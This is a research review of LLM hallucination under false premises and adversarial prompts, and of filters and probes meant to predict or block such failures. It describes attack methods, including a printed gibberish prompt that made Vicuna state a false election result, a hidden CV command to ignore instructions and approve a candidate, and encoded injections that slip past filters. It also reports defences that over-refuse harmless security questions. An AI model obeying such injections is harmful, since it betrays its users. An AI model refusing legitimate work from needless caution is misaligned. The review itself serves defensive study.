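Warnings may help less with falsehoods that use only real words. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of nine models and more than a million prompts, in which the models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes and social media discussions. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) says the researchers created the notes by adding one fabricated recommendation to each real discharge summary. One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed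 oesophagus to drink cold milk. A model might catch a fictional syndrome by its unfamiliar name, but recognising that the milk advice is wrong takes medical judgement.

### Scenes that never happened

The clinical results suggest that a model can have the knowledge it needs and not use it. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents HAUNT, a test that examines this more directly by first checking what each model can recognise.

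For each of 1,000 popular films, a model writes two true statements and two false ones. It is then given the four statements without their labels and marks each as true, false or "I don't know". Finally, in a fresh conversation, a user mentions the two false statements as favourite scenes from the film. The table shows the models' accuracy on their own statements, excluding "I don't know" answers, and the share of false scenes they accepted in conversation.

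| Model | Accuracy on its own statements | False scenes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | Very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Gemini was slightly better than Claude at telling its own true statements from its false ones, but it accepted most of the false scenes, while Claude accepted hardly any. In one exchange, Gemini praised a user's "fantastic choice" of a scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots* in which the hero accepts a scholarship abroad, although the film has no such scene. The models differ in how they treat a user's mistake, which a quiz about films wouldn't reveal.

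HAUNT has no answer key, which is part of its appeal but also a weakness. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that when a model labels a scene false and later accepts it, the original label might have been wrong. Such errors could explain some of the acceptances, but hardly most. The five models agreed well about which statements were true (Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to several raters, was 0.72), and it would be strange if more than half of the scenes Gemini labeled false turned out to be real.

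Before building HAUNT, the same team ran a simpler experiment in which a user chats about a film and then asks, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If the model doesn't confirm that there is one, the user presses once more. The 12 models tested confirmed a reference in an average of 41% of the films after the first question and 53% after the second. The team estimated from scripts and subtitles that only 11.6% of the films have one. Newer models weren't reliably better either. After the first question, GPT-4o confirmed a reference in 34% of the films, GPT-4.1 in 55% and GPT-5 in 46%.

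Some of the films really do mention Hitler, so this experiment also gives some indication of whether models that resist false claims fail to confirm true ones. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a reference in 92 of the 1,000 films after both questions, but about 116 films really contain one. It therefore missed at least 24, even if every confirmation was correct. This number is rough because the grading model made some errors and the true rate is an estimate. The most resistant model family in the test seems to have failed to agree with some users who were right, and we can't tell from the clinical figures whether a warning has the same effect.

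### False claims inside routine tasks

In HAUNT the user is chatting, and a model might accept a falsehood to be agreeable. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure when the user wants a task done. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 prompts that each rest on a false claim, and reviewed every prompt by hand. One example is a request to summarize Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he actually won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. They gave each model the prompts both alone and inside a task, which added a line about who the user was, a required output format and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

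GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the false claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they appeared inside a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 99.0% and 68.3%, and for Qwen3.5-Plus, the best of the eight models, 98.7% and 79.7%. Chen and colleagues call this drop correction suppression and measure it as the share of claims corrected in isolation that the model fails to correct in a task. That share ranged from 19% to 90% across the models.

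Two features of the design probably make these rates higher than a typical user would see. First, the prompts include an instruction against unrequested comments. Someone who says "just the summary, please" has partly asked for the behaviour that the benchmark counts as a failure, although most people would still want to hear that the speech was for something else. Second, each claim came with up to ten task versions, and the median number of tries needed to trigger a failure ranged from one to four depending on the model. The suppression rate may therefore be closer to the chance that at least one version triggers a failure than to the chance that a single request does.

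The team also looked inside one model, Qwen3.5-9B, using 134 false claims that it had corrected when they appeared alone but let through when they were part of a task. The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every word as a list of numbers called a hidden state. At the false claim, the hidden states were nearly identical in the two settings, and so was the model's uncertainty about the words. But the early layers gave the claim only about 0.6 times as much attention when it was part of a task. The hidden states for the coming answer differed most in the middle layers, and by the time the late layers returned their attention to the claim, the model was already heading towards complying with the task.

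Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both settings. The matching numbers are weaker support for this than they seem, because the same words tend to produce similar hidden states and uncertainty in two settings whether they are true or false. A better test would compare each false claim with a corrected version of the same sentence. The model's behaviour is more convincing evidence, since it corrected all 134 claims when they stood alone.

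Their intervention adds evidence of a different kind. For each claim they subtracted the hidden state that preceded compliance from the one that preceded a correction, averaged the differences over many pairs, and scaled the result to a standard length to get a direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. While the model wrote its answer, they added this direction at a middle layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{d}},$$

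where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Qwen then corrected 58.2% of the claims it had previously let through. The vector is the same for every prompt and contains no facts about Einstein or anything else, so the facts in those corrections must have come from the model. The push was not free, however. Qwen's accuracy on a set of general reasoning questions fell from 77.6% to 61.0%, and testing on false claims alone can't show whether the model also began "correcting" true ones.

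A plain warning did much less in this setting. An explicit instruction to check facts led Qwen to correct 20.5% of the claims, and even that figure may overstate the instruction's effect. In a separate check, pushing the hidden states in a random direction produced corrections on 10% of the claims, so almost any disturbance leads to a few corrections. On Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction didn't help, and the correction rate went from 39.6% to 38.1%.

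The effect of a warning probably depends heavily on both the model and the rest of the prompt, which would explain why these results differ so much from GPT-5's drop from 65% to under 8%. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models, and their prompts contained a competing instruction to leave out extra comments. A company that writes "answer only in the requested format" into its product's instructions could weaken its own warning. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.1, so the exact percentages may be out of date, but GPT-5's results in the clinical and film tests are a reason not to assume that newer models do better by default.

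If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, teaching it more facts is the wrong fix for this failure. The fix has to change when the model acts on what it can already recognise. A warning is meant to do this, and training a model to reject false requests would have to do the same. An automatic check of a question's premises could limit the warning to prompts that need it, avoiding much of the harm it does on clean prompts. None of this helps when the model can't tell that a claim is false, and HAUNT and the task experiment provide little evidence about such cases because both start from claims that models can usually identify as false.

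### Which errors could change a treatment

The clinical studies count every elaboration on an invented detail as one failure, whether the model merely defines a fictional blood test or recommends treatment based on it. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, show how much this difference in severity can matter. They put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, and sorted the errors by what a clinician who trusted the answer might do. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system or a measurement index.

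Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained at least one hallucination, but only 13.0% contained an error that could alter a treatment decision. Most of the difference comes from citations. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and the researchers found no record of 48.9% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per answer, and they found no record of 15.8%. The 89.8% figure also includes 78 answers whose only fault was a citation that the researchers couldn't check because the database request failed. Without those answers, the rate is 74.2%.

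On the broad count, the models ranged from 73% to 100%. For errors that could change treatment, they ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The large gap on the broad count therefore mostly reflects how often the models cite sources and how many of those sources can be found. The models may still differ in safety, because the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a six-point difference.

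Planted falsehoods did lead to the more serious errors, which appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of answers to the rest. The rate was similar whether the invented element was the subject of the question (29.0%) or a passing detail in a realistic one (24.8%).

The scoring partly explains the contrast, as Allaf and Ozcan point out. Most of the serious errors fell into their category for fabricated treatment protocols, which could apply only to questions that contained something invented. They also set the severity levels themselves, classing a fictional protocol as clinical and a fictional trial as only an obstacle to checking. This is largely why, among questions with an invented element, the serious-error rate was 70% for skull measurements and biomechanics and zero for case reports and landmark studies. A tester can greatly raise or lower the rate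 of "dangerous" answers by choosing what to invent.

Allaf and Ozcan did not test a warning, but their findings affect how to interpret the fall from 66% to 44%. This one-third reduction overstates the benefit to patients if the warning mainly stops models from explaining what a fictional test is, and understates it if the warning mainly stops them from recommending treatment. The grading rule can also distort the measured effect of a warning. In the orthodontic audit, an answer that contained a hedging phrase could not count as a fabricated protocol. This hardly affected the result, because only 8 of the 65 answers that otherwise qualified were hedged, and counting them raised the serious-error rate only from 13.0% to 14.4%. But a warning would probably make many more answers hedged, and the rule would then produce the same false improvement as a judge that is lenient towards hedged answers.

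## Can an input filter recognise a question that will cause a hallucination?

An input filter can recognise some questions that will cause a hallucination. It can detect gibberish from the text, and it can sometimes catch a false premise by looking it up. It is much harder to spot a well-written question with no false premise that the model will still get wrong. The best predictors for such questions use the internal state of the model that is about to answer, not just the text.

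### Refusing when the first word is uncertain

*LLM Lies* proposed an early defence in 2023, after showing that an attacker could choose the falsehood in advance. The researchers picked a false sentence, and a program swapped tokens in the prompt until the model was likely to write it. The program could start from a real question or from random tokens. Given the nonsense prompt "Elect doncmaz Howard pourvisor American party result South resulted turnoathon", Vicuna-7B replied that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Nonsense prompts produced the chosen falsehood 81% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on LLaMA2-7B-chat.

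The defence measures how certain the model is about the first token of its answer. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the entropy of the prediction is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The researchers suggested that the model refuse to answer when the entropy exceeds 1.6. With natural logarithms, that is about the entropy of a choice among five equally likely tokens. At that threshold the model would refuse 46.1% of the nonsense prompts, 61.5% of the altered questions and none of the ordinary ones.

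The filter would still let roughly half of the attacks through. Its perfect score on ordinary questions is also weak evidence, because the published percentages are all consistent with a test of only 26 prompts. A filter that wrongly refused a tenth of ordinary questions would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of 26.

The entropy check requires the answering model to read the prompt and start predicting, so it can't work from the text alone. The first token is also an odd place to look for a factual error, which may come later in the answer. One of the attacks made Vicuna write "The founder of Apple is Barry Diller", which shares its first five words with the correct answer. First-token entropy can be low even when the name that follows is wrong, or high because the model could begin a correct answer in several ways.

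### Perplexity and fluent questions

A perplexity filter does use only the text. If $P$ is the probability that a separate language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it, the perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 60 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 60 equally likely ones.

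When Liang and colleagues tested SECA, they set a tolerance of 60 and measured how far each prompt exceeded it. The average excess was about 1 for the original questions, between 0.3 and 1.1 for SECA's fluent rewordings, and between 308 and 1,255 for the gibberish that GCG produced. A filter could probably block most of that gibberish without affecting many users. But it can't separate the rewordings from the originals, because the rewordings look just as normal.

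Sharma and colleagues measured perplexity for five kinds of attack on questions about a supplied document. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets.

| Change to the question | Perplexity, financial filings | Success rate | Perplexity, deliberately false texts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps (GCG) | 400 | 5% | 57 | 24% |
| Synonym swaps (AutoDAN) | 233 | 0% | 46 | 11% |
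| Rewording guided by a judge (PAIR) | 71 | 17% | 23 | 32% |
| Rewording guided by probabilities (SECA) | 72 | 34% | 50 | 61% |
| Up to three added tokens (SRA) | 61 | 64% | 20 | 64% |

On both datasets, the attack with the lowest perplexity worked best. On the filings, a filter that blocked questions with a perplexity above 100 would stop the two attacks that rarely succeed and let the other three through. The same threshold would stop few, if any, of the attacks on the false texts, where even clumsy word swaps average 57. The questions in that dataset often include a short story, which probably makes each word easier to predict. The comparison gives no perplexities for unaltered questions, so we can't tell how many of them a given threshold would block.

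The added text can be as short as one letter. One attack put an "A" after a question about the first suspected cause of a 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. Llama-3.2-1B continued this into a multiple-choice list and picked water injection at a geothermal plant, although according to the document, people first suspected the Yangsan Fault. A filter strict enough to block a stray letter would also block many questions with ordinary typing errors.

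Perplexity might still help predict errors on ordinary prompts, since unusual text could signal an unfamiliar subject. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama2-7B in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*. The prompt's perplexity predicted hallucination with 92% accuracy for turning data into text, but only 50% for translation.

### Looking up the premise

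A filter can also compare the question with a source of facts. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, built a check of this kind for false premises. A language model first turns the question into a logical form, which names a relation and the things it connects. "Was *The Return of the King* nominated for the Academy Award for Best Director?" becomes

`Nominated("The Return of the King", "Academy Award for Best Director")`.

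A search program then looks for the closest entry in a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between things. A language model compares the entry with the logical form. If the two conflict, the system adds a warning to the prompt that the question contains a false premise. The answering model still has to work out which premise is false. The extra steps take about 0.6 seconds on top of the search.

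On questions about films and other art, the best version of the check used GPT-4o-mini and flagged 94% of the false premises and about 1% of the true ones. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o-mini whether each question contained a false premise, it flagged 44% of the false premises and 27% of the true ones. The check's accuracy depends heavily on the model that makes the comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same search method, it flagged 81% of the false premises but also 60% of the true ones. The 1% figure is also uncertain, because most of the percentages match a test with 90 false-premise questions and only 15 true-premise ones.

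Qin and colleagues then measured how often each model answered correctly, and compared their check with two simpler approaches.

| Model | Question alone | Warning on every question | Retrieved facts, no check | Premise check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.8% | 92.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.7% | 71.4% | 89.5% |
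| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 86.7% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.5% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 91.4% |

The premise check came first or tied for first with every model. For GPT-4o-mini, a general warning that the question might contain a false premise did just as well without any search, but the same warning lowered Qwen2.5's score by almost six points. Qin and colleagues attribute such losses to needless caution about true premises. The clinical studies of warnings couldn't measure this harm because they had no clean prompts. The premise check caused some of it too. In a breakdown with counts on the scale of the full 4,969-question dataset, GPT-3.5 answered 60 more false-premise questions correctly but 10 fewer true-premise ones, and Mistral answered 108 more and 14 fewer.

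These gains may not carry over to ordinary questions. The test used only yes-no questions, such as whether Hercules is in the cast of *The Return of the King*, and the correct answer to every false-premise question was "No". Telling the model that the premise is false therefore nearly tells it the answer. The dataset also contains about six false versions of each true question, so a program that always said "No" would score about 86%, which is higher than GPT-4o-mini's score without help. An open question, such as which part Hercules played, would be a harder test, because the model would have to reject the premise without being asked about it.

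The check also sometimes treats missing evidence as a contradiction. In one example, the question asks whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The search returned an entry saying that the film had won an award at the 81st Academy Awards. The system flagged the question, and the model correctly changed its answer to no, but the entry didn't contradict the premise, because a film can win both awards. The same reasoning would reject a true premise that wasn't in the database. A missing entry is a useful clue that a blood test is invented, but a real test that came out last month would be missing too.

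Even a filter that caught every false premise would miss questions that have no false premise but that the model answers wrongly. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" assumes nothing false, and neither does the earthquake question.

### Predicting the error from the model's internal state

While a model reads a prompt, it computes the hidden states described earlier. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these states whether the model's answer will be wrong. Ji and colleagues' probe took 0.05 seconds per question, compared with 3.4 seconds to write an answer.

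Their probe predicted hallucination with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. But they labelled an answer only when three automatic measures agreed, which removed borderline cases. The probe also transferred badly between tasks. When trained on translation, it was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering, which is worse than a coin toss.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared a probe with a predictor that sees only the text. To build the probe, they averaged the hidden states for questions the model answered correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference gives a direction, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, and a new question with hidden state $h$ gets the score

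$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a correct answer. The text-only predictor instead learned from a numerical summary of each question that a separate model produced.

Both predictors were trained on trivia questions and tested on other kinds of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across six models. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random question the model gets right above a random one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

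| Test questions | Text only | Internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
| School maths word problems | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On familiar trivia, a predictor using only the question's text predicted errors about as well as a probe of the model's hidden states. The text-only predictor had probably learned which topics the model often gets wrong, and this helped little on a new set of questions. A filter trained on the wording of failed prompts may have the same problem. The probe did much better on new factual questions, but neither method could predict errors on word problems.

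The probe seems to measure something like confidence. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" got some of the lowest scores. Mistral-7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores among those the model got wrong. A filter built on this signal will tend to miss confident errors, which are the ones a user is least likely to question.

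In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained a probe to predict how likely a model is to get a question wrong, which is the $p$ in the earlier formula for repeated trials. They estimated $p$ for each training question as the fraction of ten sampled answers that were wrong. Across five models and three sets of questions, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, compared with 0.50 to 0.60 for question length and 0.48 to 0.61 for the model's own stated confidence. The probe did worst on questions that require combining several facts, where detectors that read the finished answer scored up to 14 points higher.

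Prediction may get harder as models spend longer reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on maths problems at three levels of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC may have fallen because the outcome depends on reasoning the model hasn't done yet when the probe reads its state. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so the state contained some information that the simple probe couldn't use.

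Simple clues in the text can also predict errors almost as well as a probe, or better. For one small model in the same study, the length of a maths problem predicted errors better than the probe did (0.73 against 0.68). On programming tasks, probes reached 0.91 for another model, but word statistics alone reached 0.86. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found a wider gap, 0.88 for a probe and 0.66 for prompt length, but that comparison didn't include word statistics. *HALP* (2026) extends probing to models that read images.

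If a system can wait for the answer, the hidden states may add little. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a detector from output-side information, then found that adding hidden states raised its AUROC by 0.004 on open-ended tasks and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Probes that read the answer can also transfer poorly. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on answers to trivia questions and designed the labels so that clues such as answer length couldn't help. On two other datasets the AUROC was still only 0.57 to 0.74. The main advantage of running a probe before the answer is that the system still has time to handle the question differently.

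These studies trained and tested their probes on ordinary questions and tasks, so they don't show whether a probe would detect a rewording that causes a hallucination. It might detect one, because a rewording that changes the model's answer must also change its internal state. But if the rewording makes the model confident in the wrong answer, the probe could classify the question as safe. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using someone else's model over the internet usually doesn't have.

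### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter will raise mostly false alarms if risky questions are rare. Suppose users send 10,000 prompts, and 1% of them would cause a hallucination. If the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 90 prompts correctly and 495 wrongly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would cause a hallucination | 90 | 10 | 100 |
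| Would get a good answer | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general, if a share $q$ of prompts is risky, and the filter catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{qs}{qs+(1-q)f}.$$

If 10% of prompts were risky, about 67% of the same filter's flags would be correct. At 1%, its false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct. A test like Qin and colleagues', in which about six in seven questions have a false premise, makes a filter's flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

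The hypothetical filter is also much more accurate than the probes. If the scores for risky prompts and other prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that catches 90% of the risky prompts and flags 5% of the others has an AUROC of about 0.98. Under the same assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 that also flags 5% of the others would catch only about a third of the risky prompts, and about 6% of its flags would be correct.

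### What to do with a flagged question

If the system blocks every flagged prompt, it prevents 90 hallucinations and withholds 495 good answers. That is worth doing only if a hallucination is at least 5.5 times as bad as a lost answer. A hallucination might be that bad in a tool that recommends drug doses, but hardly in a general assistant, whose users would rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

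A false alarm does much less harm if the system looks something up instead. The 495 users with harmless questions still get an answer, perhaps a second later, and the developer pays for 585 searches rather than 10,000. The search has to return something useful, though, since unchecked facts made Mistral-7B much less accurate in Qin and colleagues' test.

The system could also add a warning to flagged prompts only. Suppose the warning causes needless doubt on 6% of clean prompts. Adding it to every prompt would give about 594 users needless doubt. Adding it only to flagged prompts would reduce that to about 30, and the warning would still reach 90 of the 100 risky prompts. The real number would probably be somewhat higher than 30, because the filter is likely to flag questions on which the model is already uncertain.

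Another option is to send the question to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to divide maths problems among several models, and matched the accuracy of the best one at up to 70% lower cost. They aimed to save money, but a developer could use the same method to spend more on the questions a cheap model is likely to get wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev suggest similar uses for their probe, including retrieval and abstention, but haven't yet tested whether acting on its predictions reduces hallucination.

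A mediocre filter is also more useful when flagged prompts trigger a less disruptive response than refusal, such as looking up the answer, because the developer can then set the filter to flag far more prompts. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch about three quarters of the risky prompts if it also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. Many people would accept an assistant that looked things up that often, but few would use one that refused that many reasonable questions.

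## Do filters trained on known attacks recognise new ones?

Filters trained on known attacks usually recognise close variations, but they often miss attacks from a new source. They also flag many harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The best measurements come from filters for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, so they apply to hallucination only by analogy.

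David C's blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden command for the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. An injection filter checks the CV for this command before the model processes it.

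The analogy between prompt injection and hallucination is weak in two places. Hallucination is harder to filter because the hidden text in the CV is recognisably an attack whichever model reads it, unlike the reworded algebra problem. But people who write injections try to disguise them, and few users who trigger a hallucination do, which makes hallucination easier to filter. The error rates below therefore don't carry over to hallucination filters. The kinds of mistake probably do, because a hallucination filter would also be trained on a collection of prompts that caused trouble, and could learn accidental features of that collection.

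### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

In *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), Shire and Kim trained three filters on about 27,000 prompts, roughly half of them injections. One filter used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. The other two were small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt together, in either the training data or the test data, so a filter couldn't score well by recognising a near copy of a prompt it had trained on.

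They summarise accuracy with the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flags that are right and $R$ is the share of attacks that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Test | Word frequencies | DistilBERT | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, prompts like the training data | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
| Disguised attacks caught | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| F1, medicine, law, finance and code | 0.951 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
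| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security-related prompts flagged, from public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Harmless security-related prompts flagged, written for the test | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Reformatted harmless prompts flagged | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |

The high scores on disguised attacks are less impressive than they look, because the training data contained the same kinds of disguises. These replaced letters with digits or lookalike characters, or inserted invisible characters.

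Some large failures don't show up in the average for the four specialist fields. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of the attacks that used the vocabulary of computer code, while the much simpler word-frequency filter caught 91.6%. In law, both filters caught nearly every attack but also flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts.

The filters did worst on harmless prompts about security. The word-frequency filter gave a 72% probability of attack to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 85% to a request for help writing instructions that would resist an attack. Developers trying to make a product safer are likely to send such prompts.

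These figures don't estimate how often the filters would be wrong in ordinary use, because Shire and Kim chose the prompts for their subject matter and made the reformatted ones from the same material, for example by adding an opening that looks like a developer's instruction. The 1.2% for ordinary prompts is a better guide for most products. Even at that rate, about 93% of DeBERTa-v3's flags would be wrong if one prompt in a thousand were an attack.

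A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a probability of attack of at least 90%. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for all three filters, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of the security-related prompts from public collections. With F1 at that level, the lowest average share DeBERTa-v3 flagged was 22.6%.

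They then tried a fix much like the one this report is about. They wrote 419 harmless prompts containing security language, added them to the training data and retrained the two language models.

| Harmless security-related prompts flagged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3, from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
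| DistilBERT, from public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The problem looked nearly solved when Shire and Kim tested on prompts they had written themselves. On prompts from elsewhere, DeBERTa-v3's performance hardly changed, and DistilBERT's improvement varied too much across training runs to be convincing. Whether they added 100 prompts or 419 made no clear difference. They didn't try adding harmless prompts from the public collections, which might well work better.

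Shire and Kim also tested four existing filters. ProtectAI's injection filter flagged only 8.3% of the security-related prompts from public collections, fewer than the two general safety filters, PromptGuard 2 (10.2%) and Llama Guard 3 (23.7%). This counts against Shire and Kim's suggestion that training specifically on injections causes the false alarms. ProtectAI's filter missed about 14% of attacks in the main test, but it shows that a filter can be trained on injections without flagging a third of the prompts that mention them.

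### What a test leaves out of training

A filter's score on "new" attacks depends on how they differ from the attacks it was trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026), a study from November, shows this unusually clearly by testing one kind of filter in several ways.

Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, most of which combine a task, a short document and one inserted instruction. Harmless and malicious instructions appear both inside the document and after it, so position alone doesn't reveal which instructions are malicious. Akhi withheld three types of attack from training. The two main types were encoded instructions (for instance, reversed text) and instructions split into two pieces for the model to join. The third was a handful of attacks in other languages.

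| Test | What was missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the individual prompts | 100% accuracy |
| Withheld attack types | Three whole types of attack | 75.5% accuracy |
| Unseen templates | The particular phrases and encodings, but not the attack types | 97.6% accuracy, up from 80.6% |
| Harmless encoded requests | Any harmless prompt in that form | 9.3% passed, down from 92.0% |
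| Public deepset collection | The whole source of the prompts | 22.2% of injections caught |

The random split was too easy because about 70% of its test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and every type of attack appeared in both the training and test sets. The 75.5% accuracy on withheld types is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every prompt an attack would have scored 66%.

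The rise from 80.6% to 97.6% came from adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks. Akhi tested the filter on attacks that shared no opening phrase, encoding or other template part with those examples, and the filter caught them all. So it had learned something more general than the 24 prompts.

But the filter had learned to treat encoded text as an attack. When Akhi gave it harmless requests in new encodings, the share it passed fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The test on unseen templates couldn't reveal this because none of its harmless prompts were encoded. All 24 added examples were malicious, so the filter had no harmless encoded prompts to learn from.

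This could happen with hallucination. A developer might train a filter to flag questions about invented blood tests. If the training data contains no questions about real but obscure tests, the filter can get a perfect score by flagging every unfamiliar medical name.

The deepset collection contains prompts that people wrote, unlike the ones Akhi generated. Akhi's filter caught 22.2% of the collection's 60 injections, and two versions of ProtectAI's filter caught 41.7% and 36.7%. A filter that deepset had trained on another part of the same collection caught 98.3%. That performance did not carry over to the generated prompts, where Akhi found that deepset's filter wrongly flagged 332 of 418 harmless ones.

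Akhi ran the deepset test on a filter trained without the 24 extra examples. Those examples might have helped a little, but they covered encoded and split attacks, so there is no obvious reason they would help much with attacks written in plain language.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also found that probes trained on the hidden states of language models did worse on prompts from collections left out of training. The study used 18 collections. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out each collection in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

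Probes also have this weakness, which matters because they looked like the best way to predict hallucination on unfamiliar factual questions. Using a model's internal features, a separate classifier could identify which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several collections contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. This is only part of the explanation, because there was also a 12.5-point accuracy gap on collections that mixed the two. Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training source, and none came close to closing the gap.

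*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters for harmful requests and found an even larger drop. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter on published prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. The published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid their purpose behind a professional context, so some of the drop comes from the new prompts being harder rather than from their being new.

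### Position, trigger words and topic

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues looked for the accidental cues that defences learn. They tested external filters, as well as Llama 3 and Mistral models fine-tuned with StruQ or SecAlign to resist injections.

They put two unrelated harmless questions in one prompt to test whether position had an effect. The table shows how often Mistral gave no usable answer to multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

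| Mistral model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Injections in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the defended models apparently learned to ignore whatever comes late. Accuracy on the second question was 48.6% without a defence, 19.1% with StruQ and 3.8% with SecAlign.

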